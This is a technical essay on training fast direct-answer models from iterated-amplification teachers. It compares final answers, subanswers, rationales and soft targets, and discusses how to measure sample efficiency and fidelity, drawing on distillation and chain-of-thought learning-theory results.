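# Training a fast model on the rationales, subanswers and probabilities of a slow system that breaks questions into parts

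## What a question-splitting system produces and what a student can be trained on

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another system, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger or slower, and the student is the model people then use. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named the technique. Its teachers were ensembles, groups of separately trained networks whose averaged predictions were more accurate than a single network's but took too much computation to serve many users. In a speech-recognition test, one distilled network kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by using ten networks instead of one.

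An amplified system answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, answering each one and combining the results. It does this through many calls to a model, sometimes directed by a person. The natural student for such a teacher is a direct-answer student, which is a model that answers the question without written reasoning or further calls. The amplified system also produces a lot of material besides the final answer, and whoever trains the student has to decide how much of that other material to use.

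### Why anyone would compress such a system

The most obvious reason to train a fast model on a question-splitting system's output is that the system is expensive to run. In Anthropic's research tool, a lead model splits a query among several subordinate models. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*, quotes the company's figures: the group beat a single model by 90.2% on an internal test, while multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as ordinary chats. That multiple depends on the comparison, and *Agent Primitives* (2026) reports that systems whose models communicate in text use two to four times as many tokens as a single model on the same tasks, or more. On very long inputs, splitting can be cheaper. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports an average cost of $0.99 for a system that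 makes sub-calls, on a task where having the small model GPT-5-mini read all 6 to 11 million tokens of input would cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. Training a fast model is therefore most likely to save money when the extra calls go into reasoning rather than into dividing up documents.

A single model can recover part of the benefit of the extra calls. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate each problem, then trained one model on the debates. The trained model did 4.8% better on average than a single model without this training, and slightly worse than the full debate. Like training a student on a question-splitting system, this takes many calls during training and far fewer afterwards, though *AgentArk* uses debate instead of question-splitting and its student still writes out its reasoning.

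### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification also uses the compressed model inside the teacher. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) explains the idea using AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. The program chooses each move with 1,600 steps of tree search, guided by a neural network's first guesses, and the network learns to predict the move the search chooses. Better guesses strengthen the search, which then gives the network a better target. Iterated amplification follows the same loop, with question-splitting in place of tree search.

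Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a working training procedure. They had in mind tasks such as designing a transit system, which no person can perform or judge well enough to supply correct answers. They assumed instead that a person can name useful pieces of the task and put the answers together. In their notation H is the person, X is the student, and Amplify^H(X) is the amplified system in which H consults copies of X. Because a person's time is scarce, they also trained a predictor, H′, to make the decisions that H would make. Four processes run in parallel:

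1. Draw a question Q and let H work on it with X's help. H asks a subquestion, X answers it, and after a fixed number of such exchanges H gives a final answer A. Store the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₙ, Aₙ, A).
2. Train H′ on these transcripts to predict H's decisions, meaning each subquestion and the final answer.
3. Draw further questions, answer them with H′ in H's place, and store the pairs (Q, A).
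4. Train X on those pairs by supervised learning, that is, by adjusting it to predict A when given Q.

At the start, X answers at random, and H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy H's answers. Once X is reliable on easy questions, H can answer slightly harder ones by splitting them, and X learns those answers too. This process repeats with progressively harder questions.

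The predictor, H′, trains on whole transcripts because it has to learn to split questions and combine subanswers. The student, X, trains only on the question and the final answer. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training", and they count this as a strength. Solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than solving it whole, and a student that isn't trained to imitate the pieces may learn a more efficient method.

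The student is trained to match the teacher's answer, whether or not that answer is true. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the teacher's combined answer as an approximation of the correct one. A student can therefore be judged on both accuracy, which is how often it is right, and fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the teacher's, errors included.

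### One question worked through

One of the 2018 tasks is small enough to follow by hand. A permutation s is a rule that sends each element of a set to an element of the same set, with no two going to the same place. Take the numbers 1 to 8 and let s send 1 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 7, 7 to 4, 4 to 6 and 6 back to 1. The question is where 1 ends up after s is applied 13 times, written s^13(1).

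The system can look up a single application of s but has to work out everything else. The rule for splitting is to halve the power, with one extra step if it is odd:

- s^13(x) = s(s^6(s^6(x)))
- s^6(x) = s^3(s^3(x))
- s^3(x) = s(s(s(x))), which takes three lookups

Applying the rule all the way down gives a decomposition tree, with the question at the root, its subquestions below it, and an answer at each node:

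- s^13(1) = 7
  - s^6(1) = 4
    - s^3(1) = 8 (lookups: 5, 2, 8)
    - s^3(8) = 4 (lookups: 3, 7, 4)
  - s^6(4) = 3
    - s^3(4) = 5 (lookups: 6, 1, 5)
    - s^3(5) = 3 (lookups: 2, 8, 3)
  - s(3) = 7 (lookup)

The tree has seven answers above its 13 lookups, and a student trained on final answers gets only one of the seven. For the 63rd power, the largest in the experiment, the same rule gives 31 answers above 63 lookups. The tree roughly doubles in size with every binary digit of the power, which is why nobody would want to unroll it each time and also why compressing it into a student can fail. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) points out that one call to a model cannot in general reproduce an exponentially large tree of calls. For example, a small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single pass,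 even from correct answers. Choosing a better training signal will not give a student the capacity it lacks for a computation.

In each round, the 2018 method splits a question once and has the current student answer the subquestions, so it never builds the full tree. For s^13(1), the transcript holds the subquestion s^6(1) with the student's answer, then s^6 of that answer with the student's answer again, then one lookup and the final result. The four s^3 nodes do not appear. The student learns the third power when the sampler draws it as a separate question. With this in mind, Christiano and colleagues chose a sampling rule that picks the binary length of the power first and then fills in the remaining digits at random, so about one question in 10 concerns the third power, one in 20 the sixth and one in 40 the thirteenth.

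The student doesn't have to learn the halving rule either. In this permutation all eight numbers lie on a single cycle, so 13 steps lead to the same place as 5, and a model that picked up on cycle lengths could skip most of the work. Much of the dispute is about whether a student does better when it is free to find such shortcuts or when it gets more guidance about the steps.

### What the 2018 experiment measured

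Christiano and colleagues ran the procedure on five tasks. The student had to compute powers of a permutation, evaluate chains of variable assignments, sum a function over all inputs matching a wildcard pattern, find the distance between two points in a directed graph, and identify which tree of a forest a point belongs to. A hand-written algorithm took the person's place. The problem size rose from 8 to 64, increasing by one step whenever the student could predict at least 85% of the answers in its current data.

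OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) compares the amplified model with the same kind of model trained directly on correct answers. Its stated aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to surpass it. The amplified model solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and it needed far less input from an expert. Supervised learning used tens of millions of labelled examples, while the amplified model used 6,000 queries to the decomposition algorithm for variable assignments, 7,000 for permutations, 10,000 for wildcard sums, 20,000 for the forest task and 24,000 for graph distances.

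That saves expert queries, but the student still trained on millions of examples. It trained for at least 100,000 batches of 50 contexts each, with at least eight questions per context, and saw each question-answer pair about ten times, which works out to at least roughly four million distinct pairs. H′ learned to split questions from the few thousand expert queries, then generated the student's data. Sample efficiency, meaning how few training examples a student needs to reach a given accuracy, therefore looks excellent if one counts expert queries and quite ordinary if one counts the pairs the student trained on.

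Generating the training data roughly doubled the total computation per question. Producing one answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′, about as much work as the ten or so training passes that then used that answer. A second worker generated data in parallel, so the elapsed time stayed the same.

The student also trailed its teacher throughout, as one would expect when the teacher keeps changing. The student's errors also carry over into the teacher's answers. To get s^13 right, the teacher needs two correct answers about s^6 from the student. If the student is right 95% of the time on those and its mistakes are independent, the teacher is right only about 90% of the time on s^13, and the next student then learns from the teacher's answers.

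Christiano and colleagues trained every amplified student on pairs of questions and final answers and never compared this with a richer training signal, so their experiment provides no evidence about which signal works best. They also used artificial tasks, with clean decompositions that a short program could supply, and they say their results do not show whether people can split up realistic problems. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) tested one alternative training signal with a closely related method. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, they got a stronger player of the board game Hex by training on the search's whole distribution over moves instead of the chosen move.

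### Four signals from the same run

Suppose that someone keeps everything the slow system produces on the way to s^13(1) = 7. Four kinds of training signal are then available.

| Signal | What it is in the example |
|---|---|
| Final answer | The question s^13(1) paired with 7 |
| Subanswers | The six other answers above the lookups, such as s^6(1) = 4 and s^3(8) = 4 |
| Rationale | "Thirteen is twice six plus one. Six steps from 1 lead to 4, six more lead to 3, and one more leads to 7." |
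| Soft target | A probability for each of the eight numbers, for instance 0.90 for 7, 0.05 for 3, 0.03 for 4 and 0.02 shared among the rest |

The final answer is a hard target, a single value for the student to predict. The 2018 method used this target, which is the baseline the other signals have to outperform.

Each subanswer (the answer to a subquestion) can become its own training pair, so a fully unrolled tree yields seven pairs where the baseline has one. How much the extra pairs help depends on which model produced the subanswers. In a 2018 transcript, the answers about s^6 come from the student itself, or more precisely from a running average of its recent versions, and training a model on its own outputs teaches it little.

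A rationale is written reasoning that leads to an answer or justifies it. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) asked a large language model for rationales along with its answers and trained small models to produce both. They argue that rationales contain information a small model would otherwise need many examples to infer, such as that a room's area is its length times its width, and they report needing less than half the usual number of training examples on average. Their teacher was a single large model. An amplified system's transcript can supply similar rationales, but someone has to turn its list of subquestions and subanswers into text, and a direct-answer student will never write that text when it is in use.

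A soft target is a full probability distribution over the possible answers. The probabilities in the table are invented, but they illustrate what a soft target could add. Stopping after 12 steps gives 3 and stopping after 14 gives 4, so this teacher, when it errs, tends to miscount by one. A student trained only on the answer 7 would not get that information. Hinton and colleagues argued that when the distribution is spread out, soft targets give much more information per training case than hard ones, so a student can often learn from much less data. If the teacher is nearly certain of 7, the soft target barely differs from the hard one unless the trainer flattens the distribution first. An amplified system may have no single distribution to copy, because its final answer comes out of many separate calls.

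In 2019 Evans and colleagues proposed a baseline for school mathematics problems in which a model is trained to output both the decomposition and the answer. The decomposition was only an extra training objective, and they had not tested the idea. Luo and colleagues later found in a pilot study that training on final answers alone could overfit, teaching the model a task-specific mapping that carried over poorly to other tasks. This is some reason to expect richer training signals to help, but the evidence comes from debates among models and from students that reason in writing. For a student that answers directly and learns from a question-splitting system, the question is whether adding subanswers, rationales or soft targets to the final answers lets it reach a given accuracy from fewer examples or brings its outputs closer to the teacher's.

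## Setting up a fair test of sample efficiency and fidelity

An added training signal might make the student more accurate, let it learn from fewer examples, or bring its answers closer to the teacher's (fidelity). A test has to measure these separately because a signal can improve one without improving the others. For example, a student that stops copying its teacher's mistakes becomes more accurate but less faithful to the teacher. Another student might reach 70% accuracy with half as many examples as the baseline needs, then level off at the same accuracy as the baseline.

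The tester can measure accuracy and fidelity with one comparison each on held-out questions (ones not used in training). To measure sample efficiency, the tester trains students on, say, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples, with and without the extra signal, then plots accuracy against the number of examples to find how many each version needs to reach the same accuracy.

Results at a single dataset size can mislead, because the benefit of soft targets can depend heavily on how much data the students have. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues trained pairs of identical students, one on a teacher's soft targets and one on the correct labels, and varied how much data both received. On CIFAR-100, an image-recognition benchmark with 100 classes, soft targets raised accuracy from 35% to 61% when the students had about a tenth of the teacher's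 training data. With all of the data, the gain was 2 points. The student with soft targets reached 74.4% with less than half the data, while the student with labels needed all of it.

### What counts as an example

The meaning of "fewer examples" also depends on what the tester counts. The tree for s^13(1) had seven answers above its lookups. For simplicity, we assume that the amplified system makes one model call for each of those answers and none for lookups.

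| What one tree costs or yields | Final answer only | All seven answers | Final answer and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions put to the system | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls to the teacher | 7 | 7 | 7, plus 1 if a model writes the rationale |
| Training pairs | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Words the student must predict | 1 | 7 | about 25 |

Suppose that a student trained on every answer from 1,000 trees, each with seven answers, does as well as a student trained on 7,000 final answers. The first student needed a seventh as many top-level questions but the same number of training pairs. Whether it also saved teacher calls depends on the teacher. An ordinary model that answers each question in one call needs seven calls for seven answers, whether or not the questions are related, so there is no gain per call. An amplified system has already made all seven calls by the time it gives its final answer. Keeping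 the other six answers then takes only storage, and the baseline discards them.

The result is less favorable when measured in training compute, because the student has to read the permutation again for each of the seven pairs. Training on all seven takes roughly seven times as much compute as training on one. Lanzillotta and colleagues found a similar difference between data and compute when they trained a 27-million-parameter language model on books, using three teachers of different sizes. Distillation needed less data than ordinary training, but in two of the three cases it used compute less efficiently once they included the compute for running the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised training always overtakes distillation from a fixed teacher if the student gets enough data or compute.

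That last result matters less here because supervised training needs correct answers, and people build amplified systems partly for questions where nobody has any. The realistic baseline is a student trained on more of the system's final answers, and efficiency should be measured in whatever resource limits the project. If running the amplified system is the main expense, that resource is the number of questions put to the system. If someone has a large archive of old transcripts and a small training budget, it is compute. Readers in either position can't judge efficiency from a paper that reports only the number of training pairs.

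### Two measures of fidelity

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, used two measures of how well a student matches its teacher. Take n held-out questions x₁ to xₙ, and write pₜ(j | x) and pₛ(j | x) for the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to answer j. Then:

- Average top-1 agreement = (1/n) × the number of questions on which the teacher's most probable answer is also the student's
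- Average predictive KL = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pₜ(j | xᵢ) log [pₜ(j | xᵢ) / pₛ(j | xᵢ)]

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are equal. It depends on the probabilities of all the answers, whereas agreement depends only on which answer is most probable.

The invented soft target for s^13(1) gave 0.90 to the answer 7, 0.05 to 3, 0.03 to 4, and 0.02 to the other five numbers together. Suppose one student also gives 0.90 to 7 but spreads the rest evenly over the seven wrong answers, while another gives only 0.50 to 7 but keeps the teacher's proportions among the wrong answers. Both agree with the teacher on the top answer. Their KL divergences, using natural logarithms, are about 0.06 and 0.37. The first student has the much lower divergence, even though it missed the teacher's tendency to miscount by one, because KL gives most weight to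 the answers to which the teacher gives high probability. A tester who cares about near misses should therefore also check them directly.

KL also requires a distribution from the teacher, and an amplified system often returns just one answer. In that case, agreement is the measure to start with, though it may have a ceiling below 100%. If the system answers 7 on nine runs out of ten and something else on the tenth, no student can match a new run more than 90% of the time. Running the teacher repeatedly on a few hundred held-out questions would show how high that ceiling is.

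### Why agreement needs a control student

Two accurate models often agree even if they were trained independently. Stanton and colleagues imagine three such models that are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of test items. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of items (55% where both are right and 5% where both are wrong). The 75% and 95% models must both be right on at least 70%. The 75% model therefore agrees with the 95% model more than the 55% model does, although neither was trained to copy it. In general, models with accuracies a and b agree on at least a + b − 1 of the items and at most 1 − |a − b|.

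Any signal that makes a student more accurate will tend to raise its agreement with a good teacher. To separate the two effects, Stanton and colleagues distilled a control student from an independent teacher by the same procedure and measured how often it agreed with the original teacher. If the real student agrees with the original teacher no more often than the control does, it agrees because both models are good at the task. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, the control students often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as the real students did.

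For an amplified system, the independent teacher would be another amplified system of similar accuracy, built on a different base model or given different splitting rules. This roughly doubles the cost of teacher calls. A cheaper comparison uses the same student trained without a teacher, as in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of models that classify sprays of particles from a collider. Distillation lowered the KL divergence from the teacher in all 30 pairings of teacher and student, by more than half on average. This comparison shows that the students moved towards their teachers, but not how far a different teacher would have moved them in the same direction.

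Where correct answers exist, arithmetic can help separate fidelity from agreement that arises only because both models are accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show by chance. Their score is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), and it uses the models' full probabilities instead of their top answers. Suppose two models each give 0.9 to the right answer on average, on questions with four options. Chance agreement is then 0.81 for the right answer plus about 0.003 for the wrong ones, so an observed agreement of 0.87 gives a score of only about 0.30. Goel and colleagues also point out that KL does not adjust for accuracy.

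Accuracy has a similar problem, because a signal can raise it without passing on anything the teacher knows. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, replaced the teacher's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability and so contains no information. In one image experiment, students trained on these uniform targets reached 65.7% accuracy, against 64.4% with the teacher's real targets and 64.0% with labels alone. A tester who compared only the last two figures would have credited the gain to the teacher's knowledge. The students trained on real targets did match the teacher more closely, disagreeing with it on 15% of items, against 24% for those trained on uniform targets.

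### The 2021 experiments on matching a teacher

Stanton and colleagues began with an easy case. They trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits, then distilled it into another network with the same architecture. The teacher was 84% to 86% accurate. When the student trained on 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 further images of handwritten characters, it agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test items. Since the teacher was wrong on about 15% of them, the student must have copied nearly all of its mistakes.

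They then tried ResNet-56, a larger image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100. The student again had the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible in principle. When they enlarged the training set with synthetic images, the student's agreement with the teacher rose but stayed below 80%. With little data the student was more accurate than the teacher, but its accuracy fell towards the teacher's as it became a better copy, since a perfect copy can't outperform the original.

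But when the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which was clearly more accurate than any single network, students that matched it more closely were also more accurate. Even with five networks in the ensemble, the best training recipe reached only 86% agreement on images. Students also fell short of full agreement when classifying film reviews as positive or negative, reaching 86% with a single teacher and 91% with an ensemble of five.

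Stanton and colleagues tested two explanations for the poor match. One was that the students were trained on too few examples to determine the teacher's function, so many different students could fit the training data, and most of them would disagree with the teacher on other inputs. If so, more varied training images should have helped a lot, but the best augmentation policy reached only 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary flips and crops. Distilling on images outside the teacher's training set also improved the match a little, but agreement stalled at around 85%.

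The other explanation was that training failed to find a good copy. If so, the student should disagree with the teacher even on the student's training data, and it did. With 50,000 synthetic images added, a student with the same architecture as its teacher matched it on 95% of the training examples, and on only 60% under the heaviest image distortions. Training a smaller network for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised training agreement from 79% to 83%. Stanton and colleagues also started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When a quarter of the mixture came from the teacher, training still ended at a poor copy, but at 37.5% agreement rose to nearly 100%. Good copies therefore existed, but training from a random start didn't reach them. Stanton and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to this failure of optimisation.

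The same check would be useful with an amplified teacher. A student that matches the teacher on its training questions but not on new ones probably needs more questions, or more information about each one. If it also fails to match the teacher on the training questions, the problem is different, and extra questions may not solve it. Stanton and colleagues could rule out a lack of capacity because their student was as large as the teacher, but a direct-answer student may lack the capacity to match an amplified teacher.

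### Does higher fidelity bring higher accuracy?

Two studies from 2025 seem to give opposite answers. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models of up to 14 billion parameters into students of 0.5 to 7 billion, using three training methods and 19 tasks. For the 14 mathematics and commonsense tasks, they computed the rank correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher's final answers. The correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero on 12 of these tasks and negative on the other two, which were both sets of arithmetic word problems (−0.63 on MultiArith and −0.37 on SVAMP). They also found no significant link between a student's performance on the 14 tasks and how much the wording of its reasoning overlapped with the teacher's.

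Lanzillotta and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the benefit of distillation. They measured both relative to an identical student trained on labels. The benefit was the distilled student's gain in accuracy over that student, and fidelity was its gain in agreement with the teacher. The correlation held across datasets and amounts of data, although no student became a perfect copy of its teacher.

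Much of the conflict disappears if "performance" means improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, which is how Ramesh and colleagues use the word when they discuss teacher quality and student size. If it meant accuracy, a correlation of −0.63 with agreement would be hard to believe, because accuracy and agreement are almost forced to rise together on a task like MultiArith. The 14-billion-parameter teacher was right on 96.2% of the problems. One 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 86.2%, so it could agree with the teacher on at most 90% of them. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 97.2%, so it had to agree on at least 93%. A negative correlation makes sense for improvement, because the smallest students improved the most but agreed with the teacher the least, since they were the least accurate.

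A correlation pooled over students of different sizes is therefore weak evidence of whether a given student benefits from copying its teacher more closely. Some individual results from Ramesh and colleagues closely resemble those of Lanzillotta and colleagues. When the 0.5-billion-parameter student learned from the 14-billion-parameter teacher, its agreement on MultiArith rose from 74% to 85%. Its accuracy rose from 76% to between 86% and 91%, depending on the training method.

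Dataset size probably explains some of what remains. A student with little data is much worse than its teacher, so copying the teacher moves it towards the right answers. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that the advantage of copying shrank as the data grew, and that training on labels worked better once the student had seen more data than the teacher. Stanton and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since closer copying helped when the teacher was a superior ensemble and hurt when it was no better than the student. Ramesh and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed within each group of tasks, so they couldn't test this.

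The task may also matter. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared fidelity with accuracy in image models, and they suspect that distillation works differently in language. The positive correlation they found also has a weakness, because when the teacher is much more accurate than the student, anything that improves the student also raises its agreement with the teacher. Subtracting the agreement of a student trained on labels doesn't remove that effect. They could have removed it by using a student trained by an independent teacher as a control.

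An amplified system is usually much more accurate than a direct-answer student on hard questions, which resembles the ensemble case. Fidelity and accuracy should then rise together for most of the training. On easy questions the gap may be small or absent, particularly in iterated amplification, where the teacher's subanswers come from a recent copy of the student. Closer copying could lower accuracy on those questions, and in a test that mixes easy and hard questions the two effects could cancel out in the average. Reporting results by difficulty, for instance by the depth of the decomposition tree, would avoid this.

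### Fidelity when nobody has the answers

Tasks like designing a transit system have no answer key, so testers can't measure accuracy. The hope is that the slow system applies the judgement of the person directing it, at greater length than that person could manage alone. If it does answer as its designers intended, a student is good to the extent that it gives the same answers. Fidelity is the only one of the three outcomes that testers can still measure directly, by running the slow system on a sample of new questions and comparing its answers with the student's.

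A good score on ordinary tasks doesn't show that a student is faithful to its teacher. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) describe how a student can match its teacher's task performance but differ from it in truthfulness and in how it handles ethical questions. They suggest that such questions are rare in the training data, so a small student uses its limited capacity on more common patterns. Average agreement would also miss this problem, because rare questions barely affect an average. Questions where values matter should therefore make up a much larger share of the held-out set than of the training set.

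Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that developers should state which of the teacher's capabilities a student must preserve and measure those directly, instead of inferring them from a headline score. Wang accepts that some departures from the teacher are improvements, such as dropping its overconfidence. A tester needs an answer key to sort the improvements from the losses. If there isn't one, the best option may be to examine the questions on which teacher and student disagree more closely, with a deeper decomposition or a careful human review. The tester also can't apply Goel and colleagues' correction for chance, which needs the correct answers, but can still use the control student, which requires only the two teachers' outputs.

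### Controls for comparing signals

A comparison between final answers and any richer signal needs the following controls.

- Use the same questions for every student, and hold out whole trees. If s^6(1) = 4 is a subanswer in a training tree, then asking for s^6(1) in the same permutation tests memory. Everything derived from one permutation belongs on one side of the split.
- Match the length of the targets. A student with rationales predicts about 25 words where the baseline predicts one, so it gets more training from every question. One extra student should have targets of the same length that contain no reasoning, and another should train on final answers until it has used the same compute.
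- Scramble the intermediate text, or take it from a different question. If the student gains as much from the wrong rationale as from the right one, then the reasoning in it wasn't what helped. Mismatched subanswers need more care, because they teach false facts and could make the real ones look better than they are. Correct subanswers from unrelated trees make a fairer comparison.
- Replace soft targets with uniform ones, as Mason-Williams and colleagues did, to see how much of the gain comes from softness alone.
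- Give the baseline as much tuning as its rivals. In one set of experiments, Lanzillotta and colleagues chose the training settings that suited label training best and then used them unchanged for distillation, so any bias worked against the method they were studying.
- Repeat everything with several random seeds, for the teacher as well as the student.

As an example of the last item, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained three teachers for each setting and ten students per teacher for each type of target. Each distilled student had the same starting weights and order of data as its controls, and the significance tests were corrected for the number of measures. On photographs of house numbers, some teachers clearly affected their students and others hardly did, although the teachers differed only in their random seed. An amplified system is too expensive to rebuild ten times, but with only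 one teacher and one student, researchers can't separate the effect of a training signal from luck.

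## Starting from final answers alone and estimating what intermediate steps could save

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of the final-answer baseline with language models. The names come from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow and deliberate. The teacher was Llama-2-70B-chat, a 70-billion-parameter model, running one of several multi-step procedures. The student was the same model answering without the procedure, so if it did worse than its teacher, model size couldn't be the reason.

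They ran the procedure on questions without known answers and threw away the intermediate text. For most tasks they sampled it 8 to 20 times per question and kept the majority answer. For the judging task, where the model compares two responses to a user, they ran it twice with the responses in opposite orders and dropped the example if the winner changed. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining questions and final answers.

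| Task | Multi-step procedure | Model before training | Multi-step teacher | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrase the question, then answer | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking a coin through a series of flips | Rephrase the question, then answer | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia questions containing biased information | Rewrite the question without the bias, then answer | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
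| Judging which of two responses is better | Score each criterion separately, then average | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | Reason in writing, then answer | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The figures are accuracies, except in the judging task, where they show how often the model agreed with human votes.

The judging procedure is the closest of these to a question-splitting system. The model lists criteria suited to the user's request, scores the responses on each criterion in a separate call, and averages the scores. This took about 2,100 tokens per judgement, while the student needed four. Swapping the order of the responses changed the student's verdict on 12% of pairs, compared with 30% for the teacher. The filter probably explains much of that improvement, since it removed the examples on which the teacher had been inconsistent. Training the student on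 the verdict alone worked slightly better than training it to write out the scored criteria first. On a second benchmark, MT-bench, the verdict-only student agreed with people more often in seven of eight subject categories.

Much of the gain on the last-letter task, which looks like the most impressive result, didn't come from the multi-step procedure. As a control, Yu and colleagues applied the same majority filter to the model's own direct answers. Training on those raised accuracy from 30% to 69.5%, more than half of the total gain. The student scored 98% and its teacher scored 44.5% on a single run, so they can have agreed on at most 46.5% of questions, and the student can't have been a faithful copy. It had learned the task from 200 training questions and no longer made most of its teacher's mistakes.

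In the coin task, by contrast, training on the model's own direct answers didn't help (54.5%), so the gain came from the procedure. The procedure helped partly by making the question clearer. Adding a short prompt that included the words "Flip means reverse" raised the untrained model from 56% to 67%. A student can learn a clarification like that once and use it on every question. The coin student still wrote about 50 tokens in reply to a yes-or-no question, so it may have kept some of its working in the answer. Among the successful students, only the judging student, which wrote four tokens, was clearly answering directly.

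The method clearly failed on mathematics. The student had 7,461 question-answer pairs and 5,000 training steps, compared with three steps for the last-letter student, yet it did no better than the untrained model shown eight solved examples without reasoning. Only 57% of its training answers were correct, but wrong answers alone are unlikely to explain the result, because a student trained on unfiltered answers in the last-letter task reached 87.5% accuracy even though its teacher's accuracy was 44.5%. Each mathematics problem needs its own sequence of calculations, whereas rephrasing a question or ignoring a biased hint is much the same operation every time.

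Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so the 7% figure is not an estimate of what a student could do now. Yu and colleagues also mention methods that remove the written steps gradually. These methods did better than removing the steps all at once, but worse than written reasoning. For mathematics, they didn't vary the number of training pairs or train a student on the intermediate text, so we can't tell from their results whether that student needed more examples, a different training signal, or room to write out its reasoning. Learning theory offers a way to separate these possibilities.

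### A learner that sees one token or the whole chain

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical model for comparing learning from final answers with learning from full reasoning. A next-token rule f reads a string and produces one token. The system appends that token to the string and applies f again, until it has produced T tokens. The last token is the answer, and the full sequence of T tokens is the chain of thought, or chain for short. The learner knows that f belongs to a class of rules F, but not which rule it is. Its training examples contain the question and either the last token or all T tokens. In both cases, the test scores only the final answer.

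The sample complexity m(ε, δ) is the number of training questions that guarantees an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For instance, a model trained on m(0.01, 0.05) questions has at least a 95% chance of being wrong on no more than 1% of new questions.

A small case shows why the chain can help. Take the permutation s from earlier, which sends 1 to 5, 5 to 2, and so on around a single cycle of eight numbers. Suppose that s is the same in every question, that the learner doesn't know it, and that each question gives a starting number and asks where 13 steps lead. The chain from 1 is 5, 2, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6, 1, 5, 2, 8, 3, 7. From that one example, the learner can see where s sends all eight numbers and so answer every later question. With the final answer alone, it learns only that 1 ends at 7. Any permutation of eight numbers is the 13th power of some permutation, so the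 remaining starting numbers could still end anywhere except 7. The learner needs final answers for seven different starting numbers before it can work out the eighth by elimination.

The advantage isn't guaranteed, however. Joshi and colleagues first prove a bound that is the same with or without the chain. If F contains a finite number of rules, |F|, then

m ≤ (2/ε)(ln |F| + ln(1/δ)).

The length of the chain, T, doesn't appear in the bound, because each rule in F gives just one mapping from questions to answers, however many steps it takes. The bound technically covers real neural networks, because their weights have limited precision. A network with a billion 16-bit weights belongs to a class of at most 2 to the power of 16 billion functions. For a 1% error rate, the bound is about 2.2 trillion examples, which is far too many to be useful.

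### How the number of examples grows with the length of the chain

For infinite classes of rules that output 0 or 1, the usual measure of size is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. A class with a small VC dimension can't fit arbitrary labels on many inputs, so a rule that fits the training data is likely to be right on other inputs too.

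Let d be the VC dimension of the single-step rules. Joshi and colleagues showed that, for a fixed ε and δ, a learner that sees only final answers needs at most on the order of dT examples. They also constructed classes where it needs that many. For any learner given fewer than dT/2 examples, there is a rule in these classes on which, with probability at least 0.8, it is wrong at least a quarter of the time. If the learner also sees the intermediate steps, on the order of d log T examples are enough.

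The difference comes from how many strings the learner has to consider. With the chain, it knows which strings the rule was applied to during training, so a thousand questions with 20 steps each give 20,000 strings. Without the chain, the intermediate tokens could be anything. Each question can then continue in about 2^20 ways, and a thousand questions give up to a billion strings. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of strings, so for T steps it grows with log T when the learner has the chain and with T when it doesn't.

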